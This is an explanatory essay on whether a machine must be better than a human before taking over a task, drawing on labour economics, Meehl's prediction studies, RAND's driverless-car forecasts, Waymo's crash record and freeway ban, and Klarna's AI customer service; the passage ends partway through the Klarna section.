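# Must a machine be better before it replaces a human at a task?

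## What it means for a machine to take over a task

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. In examples from Restrepo's *Automation* (2023), a review of the economics literature, threshing machines replaced farm labour, spinning machines replaced skilled artisans, and industrial robots and payroll software later took work from welders and clerks. A common rule of thumb is that a machine should replace a human at a task only when it does the task better.

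The rule explicitly claims that a machine must be better than a human before it takes over a task. It usually also implies that being better is sufficient, so that once the machine is better, there is no further reason to keep the human. These claims are independent. Someone can hold that a hospital must never use an inferior machine and also that using a superior one needs some further justification.

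Firms sometimes replace people with machines that are no better at the task. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's complaint that self-checkout kiosks are slow, scan badly and keep getting stuck. Shops install them anyway because they lose no money by it. It also seems doubtful that a machine will replace people once it is better than they are. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that in 2017 a model named CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, yet American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. The evidence is unclear, though, because Mousa also reports that the accuracy of such tools can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

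### Tasks, jobs and assistance

A task is a unit of work with a result that someone can specify, such as reading one scan. A job is a bundle of tasks. According to a US Labor Department list reproduced by the careers site Roadtrip Nation, the tasks of a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, include obtaining patients' histories, interpreting CT, MRI and ultrasound images, writing reports on the findings, and communicating results to other doctors, patients or families.

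Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images. A reader objected under the article that much of the remaining time went to teaching and interventional radiology (procedures that a doctor performs with the help of imaging), which not every radiologist does, and that the study counted meals as working time. The objection seems fair, and the share for a typical radiologist is probably above half. Even so, a machine that read every scan perfectly would leave much of the job to radiologists.

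When a machine takes over a task, the effect on the worker depends on the tasks that remain. Computers took over much the same routine work from accounting clerks and inventory clerks, such as spotting discrepancies, compiling tables and doing arithmetic in bulk. Yet accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell, according to research by the economists Autor and Thompson that Harford (2025) describes in *Whose job is safe from AI?* Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI on an occupation depends partly on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Counting the tasks a machine can do is therefore a poor way to predict who will lose their job.

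A machine *takes over* a task when it does the task without a human doing it too. It *assists* when a human still does the task with its help and is responsible for the result. The US Food and Drug Administration draws nearly the same line for imaging software, according to Works in Progress. It puts software in one category if a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the chart, and in another if no physician has to. Assistive software only has to match tools already on the market, but makers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject any scan outside its competence, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

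Most of what radiologists now do with AI is assistance. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers*, mentions deciding which scans are urgent, improving image quality and helping to summarise reports. But the same product can assist with a task or take it over, depending on how it is used. In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for breast cancer screening, announced European certification for a mode in which the software reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. Vara also sells its software as decision support, which is assistance, and as an independent second reader for programmes that read each mammogram twice. This last use is harder to classify. The software has taken over the second reading but only helps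 a human with the larger task of deciding about the patient, so whether a machine has replaced a person depends on how narrowly the task is defined.

### The task model

In economists' standard approach, which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, trace to a 1998 paper by Zeira, production is a set of tasks. To make a car, for example, a firm has to design it, procure parts, assemble them, weld them and so on. For each task, the firm compares workers of various skills with machines by dividing the hourly cost of each by the amount of work it does in an hour, and chooses the cheapest. Automation moves a task from workers to machines. The workers lose that task, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect, and the task becomes cheaper, which is the productivity effect. Cheaper production can raise demand for the tasks that people still do, so wages can rise or fall overall.

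Acemoglu and colleagues found evidence of the displacement effect when they compared 500 groups of American workers, sorted by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, from 1980 to 2016. In a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent.

In the model, technology that assists workers takes no task away from them, but it can still hurt them. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but if customers want only so many holes, drillers have less work and their wages can fall. For this reason Acemoglu and colleagues object to using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works with labour.

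The model assumes that, within a narrowly defined task, the machine is a perfect substitute for the worker. Restrepo notes that this assumption can be relaxed to allow for machines that still need people to tend them, as early weaving machines did, or for customers who prefer to deal with a human. The model also treats tasks one at a time, which can lead to wrong predictions. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that AI can still take over a step at which the human has the advantage, however large that advantage is, if the costs of the neighbouring steps make it cheaper to run the steps as one chain.

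### Absolute and comparative advantage

To a firm, doing a task better matters only through its effect on cost, which includes the value of the other work the machine could have done. Suppose a law office has one machine and one employee, and both do equally good work.

| | Letters per hour | Contracts per hour | Letters given up per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Human | 4 | 4 | 1 |

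The machine has an *absolute advantage* in both tasks, meaning it gets more done in an hour. But the office gives up two letters for each contract the machine reviews, and only one for each contract the human reviews. The human therefore has the *comparative advantage* in contracts, meaning the office gives up less other work when the human reviews them.

Say the office needs four contracts reviewed within the hour and as many letters as possible. If the machine reviews the contracts, it spends 24 minutes on them and drafts 12 letters in the time left, while the human drafts 4, for a total of 16. If the human reviews the contracts, the machine drafts letters for the whole hour and produces 20. The office gets four more letters by giving contract review to the human, who is worse at it. Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes the same point with a textbook example,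 the investor who types faster than anyone but still hires a secretary because typing would take time away from making deals.

This depends on machine time being scarce and therefore having a price. If the human costs $30 an hour, reviewing a contract takes $7.50 of the human's time or a tenth of an hour of the machine's, so the human is cheaper when the machine costs more than $75 an hour. Drafting a letter also takes $7.50 of the human's time but only a twentieth of an hour of the machine's, so the machine is cheaper when it costs less than $150 an hour. Between those two prices, the office divides the work as above. Over $150, the human does everything, despite being worse at both tasks. Under $75, the machine does everything. The machine's abilities are the same in all three cases. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) states the general result that the relative price of humans and machines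 is what counts, so people can stay employed even when AI is more productive at every task.

Suppose machine time becomes plentiful and costs $5 an hour. An hour of contract review by the human still saves the office 24 minutes of machine time, but those minutes are now worth only $2. The human's comparative advantage is unchanged, yet the office will pay at most $2 an hour for the work. If the human cannot live on that wage, or the law forbids it, the machine reviews the contracts too.

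In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out this case for a whole economy in which computing power can do all valuable work and keeps growing. He argues that if people and machines went on specialising, as two trading countries do, the economy would become lopsided, with ever more of the machines' output and a fixed amount of the humans'. Machines must therefore eventually help with any work that growth requires, such as producing energy. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the worker, which is the $2 in the example. People may keep some other work, perhaps hospitality, but the same cost caps their pay. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, though total wages still end up at least as high as before the change, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources.

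Smith disagrees about abundance, arguing that however much AI there is, a richer society finds more valuable uses for it. Diverting AI to a lesser task therefore means giving up more and more value, which leaves room for people. This argument depends on that value rising without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of an extra unit of computing power instead levels off at a positive constant, which is enough to keep wages above zero but too little to make them grow with the economy. Comparative advantage protects people when machines are limited by something people do not need, such as chips. But Smith concedes that both need energy, and the owners of AI could bid up its price beyond what people can pay. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they were replaced anyway. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) sensibly concludes that comparative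 advantage implies some human labour will stay useful, but not how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

### Four questions

People who argue about whether a machine should take over a task are often answering different questions.

Whether a machine can do a task is a question about capability. That question includes whether the machine is "better" than a human, and the difficult choices of which measures of success to use and which human to compare it with.

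Restrepo separates what is feasible from what is worthwhile. If know-how is the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, but if computing power is the constraint, they leave a known method unused until machine time is cheap enough. Liability can also affect whether automation is worthwhile. Works in Progress reports that some American malpractice insurers cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, so a hospital could have an accurate autonomous reader and be unable to afford to use it.

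Restrepo treats people's acceptance of a machine as part of its cost, arguing that a machine with enough computing power could make up for any missing human touch. That may be right about a patient who would switch to a machine therapist if it were good enough, but it leaves out people who object to a machine judge no matter how well it judges.

A machine can take over a task while people keep most of the authority over its use. Vara's software has taken over a task when it reports a normal mammogram, but national guidelines still govern whether a screening programme may use it that way. A monitoring system also returns a clinic to full radiologist reading if performance drifts outside set limits. That monitor is software too, so a machine already helps determine when a machine should stop. Handing over authority to set goals and make rules for a whole society would be a much larger step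 than handing over any task.

Depending on which of these questions people put first, they arrive at different answers to the one in the title:

- A machine should take over a task only if it does the task better than a human.
- It need only be cheaper, once the cost of its errors is added to the cost of running it.
- Private profit is too low a bar, because people who have no say in the decision may lose more than the firm gains.
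- Some tasks should stay human however well machines do them.

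## The view that a machine must first do the task better

The best case for the rule starts from people who bear the errors of whoever does a task, but who did not choose the machine and often cannot avoid it. Examples are a cyclist riding beside a driverless taxi, who has not agreed to its risks as the passenger has, and a patient whose hospital buys software to read scans. These people have little to complain about if the machine makes fewer errors than the human it replaces, but if it makes more, they bear extra risk so that someone else can have a cheaper or quicker service.

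Strictly, this argument only requires the machine to be no worse. Safety engineers in other industries have a criterion of this kind, "generally at least as good as", which appears in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). For driverless cars the usual criterion is slightly stricter. It goes by the name of positive risk balance, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) defines as being safer than a human driver, typically in deaths per mile. A German ethics commission took this line in 2017, tying the release of driverless cars to evidence that they are safer than human drivers, according to Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*

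A machine that does better on average may still leave some people worse off, so a better average does not fully satisfy the argument. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) takes an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which society might refuse to accept driverless cars that reduced deaths overall but killed more cyclists. The rule that a machine must do better exists to protect people such as these cyclists. Taken seriously, it requires that no group exposed to the machine end up worse off, which is harder to achieve than reducing total harm and much harder to check.

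### The harm of refusing a better method

The same argument also applies to keeping a human on a task. Patients choose neither a doctor's errors nor a program's, so if the program makes fewer errors, keeping the doctor on the task harms them.

The evidence that experts are often the worse option goes back to a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. He compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction or diagnosis. In *clinical* prediction, an expert forms a judgment from the person's test scores, interview ratings and life history. In *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction, a formula combines the facts. Decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert.

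*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were on average only about 10 percent more accurate than experts in studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. Experts were more accurate in no more than 5 percent, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, so roughly half of the comparisons were close to a tie.

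A rule that the machine must be *better* would keep the expert in all of those ties without improving accuracy. Where the formula is more accurate, keeping the expert harms people. If a clinic gets 600 out of 1,000 predictions right, a method that is 10 percent more accurate would get about 660 right, sparing about 60 people from errors.

These studies tested one task, combining facts that someone had already gathered. Some of those facts, such as the interviewers' ratings, were themselves human judgments. The findings are a good reason to let a formula make the prediction, but they do not show that a machine should conduct the interview.

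Harm from refusing a machine is also harder to see than harm from using one. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the police investigate and the victim can usually be identified. Nobody can identify the people who would have lived if the cars had arrived five years earlier, so their number has to be estimated with a model.

### RAND's forecast of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, modelled the effects of releasing driverless cars at different levels of safety. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

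*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model in which the user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will get safer, when driverless cars will arrive, how fast they will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then estimates the deaths each year with and without driverless cars. It does not predict whether any of the assumptions will come true.

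Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions. In most of them, releasing the cars early saved more lives in the near term, and in none did waiting save more in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety on release, against the average driver | 10 percent better | nearly perfect |
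| Cars are about 90 percent safer | by 2035 | on release |
| Cars drive 80 percent of all miles | by 2060 | by 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation shows that the difference arises mainly because the cars in the early scenario start to spread 20 years sooner and become much safer soon afterwards. Suppose that the cars' share of all miles rises in a straight line in both scenarios. In the early one, it averages 40 percent over the 40 years to 2060 and then stays at 80 percent for ten more. By 2070, driverless cars have driven as many miles as the whole country drives in 24 years, compared with 12 years' worth in the late scenario. That two-to-one ratio is close to the ratio between RAND's totals. Only about two of the 24 years' worth comes before 2035, while the early cars are still improving, so their safety on release hardly affects the total.

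The result depends heavily on the second condition. If the early cars never became more than 10 percent safer, they would prevent a tenth of the deaths in 24 years of driving, or 2.4 years' worth. The late cars would prevent nine-tenths of the deaths in 12 years of driving, or 10.8 years' worth. Waiting would then save more than four times as many lives.

Kalra and Groves expected wide release to make driverless cars safer sooner, because the cars learn from the miles they drive and small test fleets drive few miles. They accepted that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without wide release, but they thought such quick improvement implausible.

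The two scenarios also assume that people go on adopting the cars whatever happens on the road. RAND quotes Kalra as warning that a backlash after a crash could bring the whole industry to a halt, and that the right moment for release is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the rough calculation above, a backlash that delayed adoption by 20 years would wipe out the benefit of starting early. (Kalra's husband was at the time co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company. RAND states that this had no influence on the work.)

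Neither scenario has happened. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the leading American operator, drove about 74,000 miles without a human driver that year, all in Phoenix. By the end of 2024 its total was about 50 million, or one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same urban areas over the period. Yet Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that over those miles its cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers.

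So Waymo went far past the 10 percent mark while its cars were still a tiny part of traffic, which is roughly what Kalra and Groves had thought implausible. The evidence comes from one company, on surface streets in a few cities, and it concerns crashes rather than deaths. Still, it weakens the argument that cars must go on general sale to become much safer, though not the argument that delay does harm, because people kept dying in ordinary cars during those years.

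The worry about a backlash also looks justified, though the backlash seems to have been smaller than Kalra feared. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues judge that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes. Waymo's programme continued despite the crashes at the other two companies.

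### Two measurements of Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The main results are similar, but some of the city figures differ widely.

| | Waymo, through June 2026 | IIHS, 2021 to 2024 |
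|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| What counts | crashes with any reported injury | crashes a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference overall | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
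| Austin | 84% fewer | 3% more |

Driverless-car companies report more of their crashes than human drivers do, and both comparisons have to account for this. Until 2025, federal rules required the operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of all their crashes to the police, and about a third of those that injure someone.

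Waymo calculates the human injury crash rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises that rate from about 2.6 to 3.77, on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and 74 percent fewer without it.

IIHS adjusted the machines' crash count. Three researchers read reports on 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept 22 percent, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. They took the human crash rate from police records without adjusting it, again excluding freeways. The method depends on the researchers' judgment, and the descriptions they read often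 lacked detail. But it doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report.

Geography probably explains most of the disagreement over San Francisco. IIHS estimates that humans there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would only raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. But IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars in those years drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo weights the human rate by the districts where its cars drive, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's method is closer to the comparison the rule requires, between the machine and a human on the same streets, though it relies on the company's model of how risk varies across a city.

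The Austin figure (4 percent in IIHS's press release) is very weak evidence because it rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48 percent below the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin.

The two comparisons nearly agree on injuries, since IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Both figures make the machine look a little safer than it is, because some of the cars had no passengers to injure. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS kept. Teoh and colleagues consider this a statistical bias but also a possible public benefit, provided that robotaxis do not add to traffic.

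Lin's worry about cyclists can now be tested, at least for Waymo. IIHS counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than for human drivers, but three is too few to show anything. In Waymo's larger record, the gains have so far extended to people outside the car. Nine crashes injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had about 65. For pedestrians, the numbers were 7 and 93.

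Deaths are harder to compare. IIHS found no fatal crash involving a driverless car, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* calculates that a car would need to go 482 million kilometres, or about 300 million miles, without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99 percent confident that it was safer than a human. Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone are less rare, and Waymo reports 95 percent fewer of them than human drivers would have had, which works out to about 3 instead of 58.

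The rule that a machine must be better before it takes over a task is hard to apply, because someone has to know that the machine is better. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that test driving could not establish this in advance for self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and for some measures hundreds of billions, which would take the test fleets of the time decades or centuries. In practice, a regulator has to let the machine take over the task somewhere before the evidence is complete. The regulator can then use the rule to decide how far to expand the machine's use as results come in.

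### The freeway ban

Waymo's crash record covers only surface streets. Its cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. At the launch, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

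On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market. Its spokesperson said the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

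Waymo's cars had failed in similar ways on ordinary streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after several passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, and a pause in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets.

So the same machine is well ahead of people at avoiding injuries and apparently behind them at obeying closures and police officers. The later discussion of what "better" means considers how to weigh one against the other. The injury figures can't settle whether the machine is better, because neither comparison includes freeways. Injury counts also miss dangerous habits that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as driving through a row of cones and happening to miss the workers.

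The department based the ban on the repeated incursions, not on a comparison with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into road works by mistake. In that respect it required more than parity. If Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on freeways, as they do elsewhere, the ban will lead to some avoidable injuries. It still seems reasonable, because Waymo's earlier fix had failed and road workers on foot are exposed to the machine's errors without having a say in its use. The ban is also narrow. The state treated freeway and city driving as separate tasks and let Waymo continue driving on city streets, where it has a long record.

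### Demanding more than parity

The public tends to want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, measured how much safer in China and South Korea. They showed people a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. Half of the participants judged the risks for human-driven cars and half for self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept the risk of death, self-driving cars had to be about five times as safe as human-driven ones. For the risk of injury, they had to be 4.0 times as safe in South Korea and 2.4 times as safe in China.

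Insurance Journal (2018) describes a scale that Liu proposed based on an earlier Chinese survey. On this scale, self-driving cars are unacceptable if they are less safe than human drivers, tolerable if they are four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable only if they are a hundred times as safe, which is comparable with rail and air travel.

Regulators would be mistaken to use such answers directly as a standard. The risk from human drivers that half of the South Korean participants would accept was an eighth of the country's actual road death rate. In China, it was about a ninetieth. By their own answers, these people should want human driving banned too, but they put up with it because they need to get around.

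Shariff and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,745 people in the United States. They asked half how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half how safe a human ride-share driver would have to be. Only 11 percent of the first half would accept a car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, which was RAND's threshold for early release. The researchers suspected that people were comparing the car with their own driving. The typical respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving more highly required a safer car. In a second survey, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers.

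But overconfidence is not the whole explanation. In a third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. These participants then rated themselves about 12 percentile points lower and required less safety from a human taxi driver, but the safety they required from a self-driving car did not measurably change. On average, participants across the study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

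Psychologists call this reluctance to rely on a machine that performs as well as a person *algorithm aversion*. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that it comes more from distrust than from fear. When they described a taxi driver and a self-driving car as equally safe, people found the car's risks less acceptable, and lower trust in the car accounted for the difference.

Shariff and colleagues also point to *betrayal aversion*, a special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect. In one experiment they cite, people preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. If all these failures are equally bad, the people who chose the first vaccine accepted nearly twice the risk to avoid a betrayal.

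Whether the demand for much more than parity can be defended depends on who makes it and why. A careful driver has a good reason not to ride in a car that is only slightly safer than average, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Someone who wrongly believes they are a careful driver has a bad reason, but it is their own choice. Neither has grounds for keeping the car off the road, because what matters to everyone else is how it compares with the drivers they would otherwise meet, who are average by definition. Pedestrians and cyclists seem to see this. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 survey in which they viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

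Distrust is easier to defend, because a claim that a car is 10 percent safer can easily be wrong. Detecting so small a difference takes an enormous number of miles, and the choice of benchmark can change the result by much more than that, as it did in San Francisco. Most disputes about method would not overturn an 80 percent advantage. Demanding a wide margin is therefore partly a way to be sure that the difference is real.

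Machines also share faults. A bad human driver endangers the people near one car, but a fault in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it. That is why the company recalls vehicles by the thousand and why three of them could drive into the same closure. Since a software update or a move to a new kind of road could bring a fault that past miles did not reveal, it makes sense to want a margin of safety over human drivers.

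Requiring a larger safety margin would not meet some other objections. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a lower net risk than human drivers is not enough, and lists complications such as the transfer of risk between groups, negligence and equity. A car could be a hundred times safer on average and still drive at road workers. Separate conditions, like the one California has imposed, address such problems directly and let the machine keep doing the work it does well.

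The case for requiring a wide margin weakens as evidence accumulates, because more people are injured while regulators wait for it. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the human record. Measured by injuries on the surface streets where it operates, Waymo is now between five and six times as safe as the human benchmark, a wider margin than respondents asked for in the surveys in China and South Korea. The company estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction that would have been lost if regulators had insisted on a hundredfold improvement before allowing the cars on the road.

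## The view that it is enough for the machine to be cheaper

On this view, a machine can take over a task that it does worse than a human, provided the saving is large enough. People often accept worse products because they cost less, as when they buy factory-made furniture although a cabinetmaker would do finer work. According to Customer Experience Dive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, expects AI to become the customer service that everyone gets because it is cheap, while talking to a person becomes a luxury like handmade furniture.

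A cheaper machine can also serve people who had no service before. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between a machine's advice and no advice, so the lawyer's lower error rate is irrelevant to them. The same may be true of some patients in Utah, where an AI system renews prescriptions for $4. This argument fails if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Serving new customers also doesn't replace a human, so the argument doesn't justify taking the human away from people who already have one.

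The savings can also pay for other things. Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47 percent of customer enquiries. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, the company retrained many of the affected staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, and its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. Even if the chatbot answers some questions worse than a person would, customers may prefer having both the chatbot and the design advisers. But another company could have kept the savings instead of spending them this way.

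### Quality-adjusted cost

A machine that is cheap to run can still be expensive if it makes costly mistakes. The *quality-adjusted cost* of a task is the cost of doing it plus the expected cost of errors, which is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error.

Suppose an insurer pays $10 for a human to handle a claim, and humans get 2 percent of claims wrong. A machine handles a claim for $1 but gets 8 percent wrong. If an error costs *L* dollars, the quality-adjusted cost of a claim is 10 + 0.02*L* for the human and 1 + 0.08*L* for the machine. The machine saves $9 on each claim but adds 0.06*L* in error costs. Although it makes four times as many errors, it is cheaper overall whenever an error costs less than $150.

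But the insurer may not bear the whole cost of an error. If customers bear half of it, in lost money or hours on the phone, the insurer compares 10 + 0.01*L* with 1 + 0.04*L*. It then switches to the machine whenever the full cost of an error is below $300.

| True cost of an error | Human, all costs | Machine, all costs | Human, insurer's costs | Machine, insurer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12 | $9 | $11 | $5 |
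| $200 | $14 | $17 | $12 | $9 |
| $400 | $18 | $33 | $14 | $17 |

When an error costs $200, the insurer gains $3 a claim by switching, while its customers lose $6. Competition might force the insurer to pass on its $3 as lower premiums, but the customers would still be $3 worse off. So "cheaper" is a defensible standard only if it counts everyone's costs, and firms have no automatic reason to count the costs that fall on others.

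Making the machine even cheaper would hardly change the comparison. If it cost nothing to run, the break-even cost of an error would rise only from $150 to $167, whereas cutting its error rate from 8 to 5 percent would double the break-even to $300. Once a machine costs a tenth as much as a person, whether it saves money depends mostly on its errors, which brings this view closer to the demand for a better machine. Near the break-even point, the firm saves almost nothing by replacing a person, only six cents a claim when an error costs $149. Economists call this so-so automation.

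The example also assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose an error costs $20 on nine claims out of ten and $2,000 on the tenth, and the error rates are unchanged. Giving every claim to humans then costs an average of $14.36 per claim, and giving every claim to the machine costs $18.44. But if the insurer can identify the high-risk claims in advance, it can give those to humans and the rest to the machine, for an average of $7.34. An insurer that treated claims handling as a single task would keep humans on all of it and pay nearly twice as much.

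### The risk-adjusted rule

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, generalise this comparison. In their model, an organisation lowers its costs by replacing a human with an AI system if and only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C is the cost of the human, R is the risk of using the human, C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the AI system, and λ is how much the organisation cares about risk. In the insurance example, C is $10, C′ is $1, R and R′ are the two error rates, and λ is the cost of an error to the insurer. The rule then gives the same break-even of $150.

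The generalisation is useful because R′ covers more than errors. Banerjee and Singh define R′ as a weighted sum of reliability risk (mistakes and instability), compliance risk (trouble with regulators and courts) and reputational risk (public backlash and lost trust). They suggest that compliance may matter most in healthcare and reputation in customer service. If letting a machine decide claims added $4 a claim in expected legal costs, the insurer's saving would fall from $9 to $5 a claim, and the break-even cost of an error would fall from $150 to about $83.

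Banerjee and Singh's model sets out what would minimise an organisation's costs. They do not offer it as a description of how firms behave. The model assumes that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of people rises with skill. The rule would hold without that assumption, since it only compares two sums, but predictions such as flatter management hierarchies depend on it. In the model, highly skilled workers can be the most exposed to replacement because they cost more. That result assumes a worker's risk stays the same as skill rises, which seems unrealistic, since firms often pay for skill to reduce expensive mistakes.

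The model's choice has a sharp threshold, so a small fall in price or risk can shift a whole task to the machine at once. Once the machine is cheaper on this measure, the organisation has no reason to go back, as long as the machine's costs do not rise, human costs and outside constraints stay the same, and switching is free. A firm that replaces people and then rehires them must therefore have seen one of these conditions change, or have misjudged the costs or risks at the start. The model leaves out such misjudgements, because the organisation in it knows every cost and risk. In practice, R′ is the hardest of these to know, since many of the machine's errors appear only after it has started work.

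Surveys of executives suggest that firms often misjudge the return on AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return and 16 percent had spread across the whole company. Nearly two-thirds of the executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* (Thubron) mentions another survey, in which 56 percent of chief executives had seen no cost or revenue benefit from AI.

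This is only indirect evidence of how often feasible automation pays. The surveys cover AI projects of every kind, including many that replaced nobody, and a project can fall short of its promised return and still make money. The IBM figures also date from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since. But the surveys undermine the idea that a firm's decision to automate is itself good evidence that automation was cheaper.

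### Klarna

Customer service is a good test of the view because several large firms have publicly replaced people there and then changed course. Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Conversations took two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 percent, apparently because the assistant made fewer errors.

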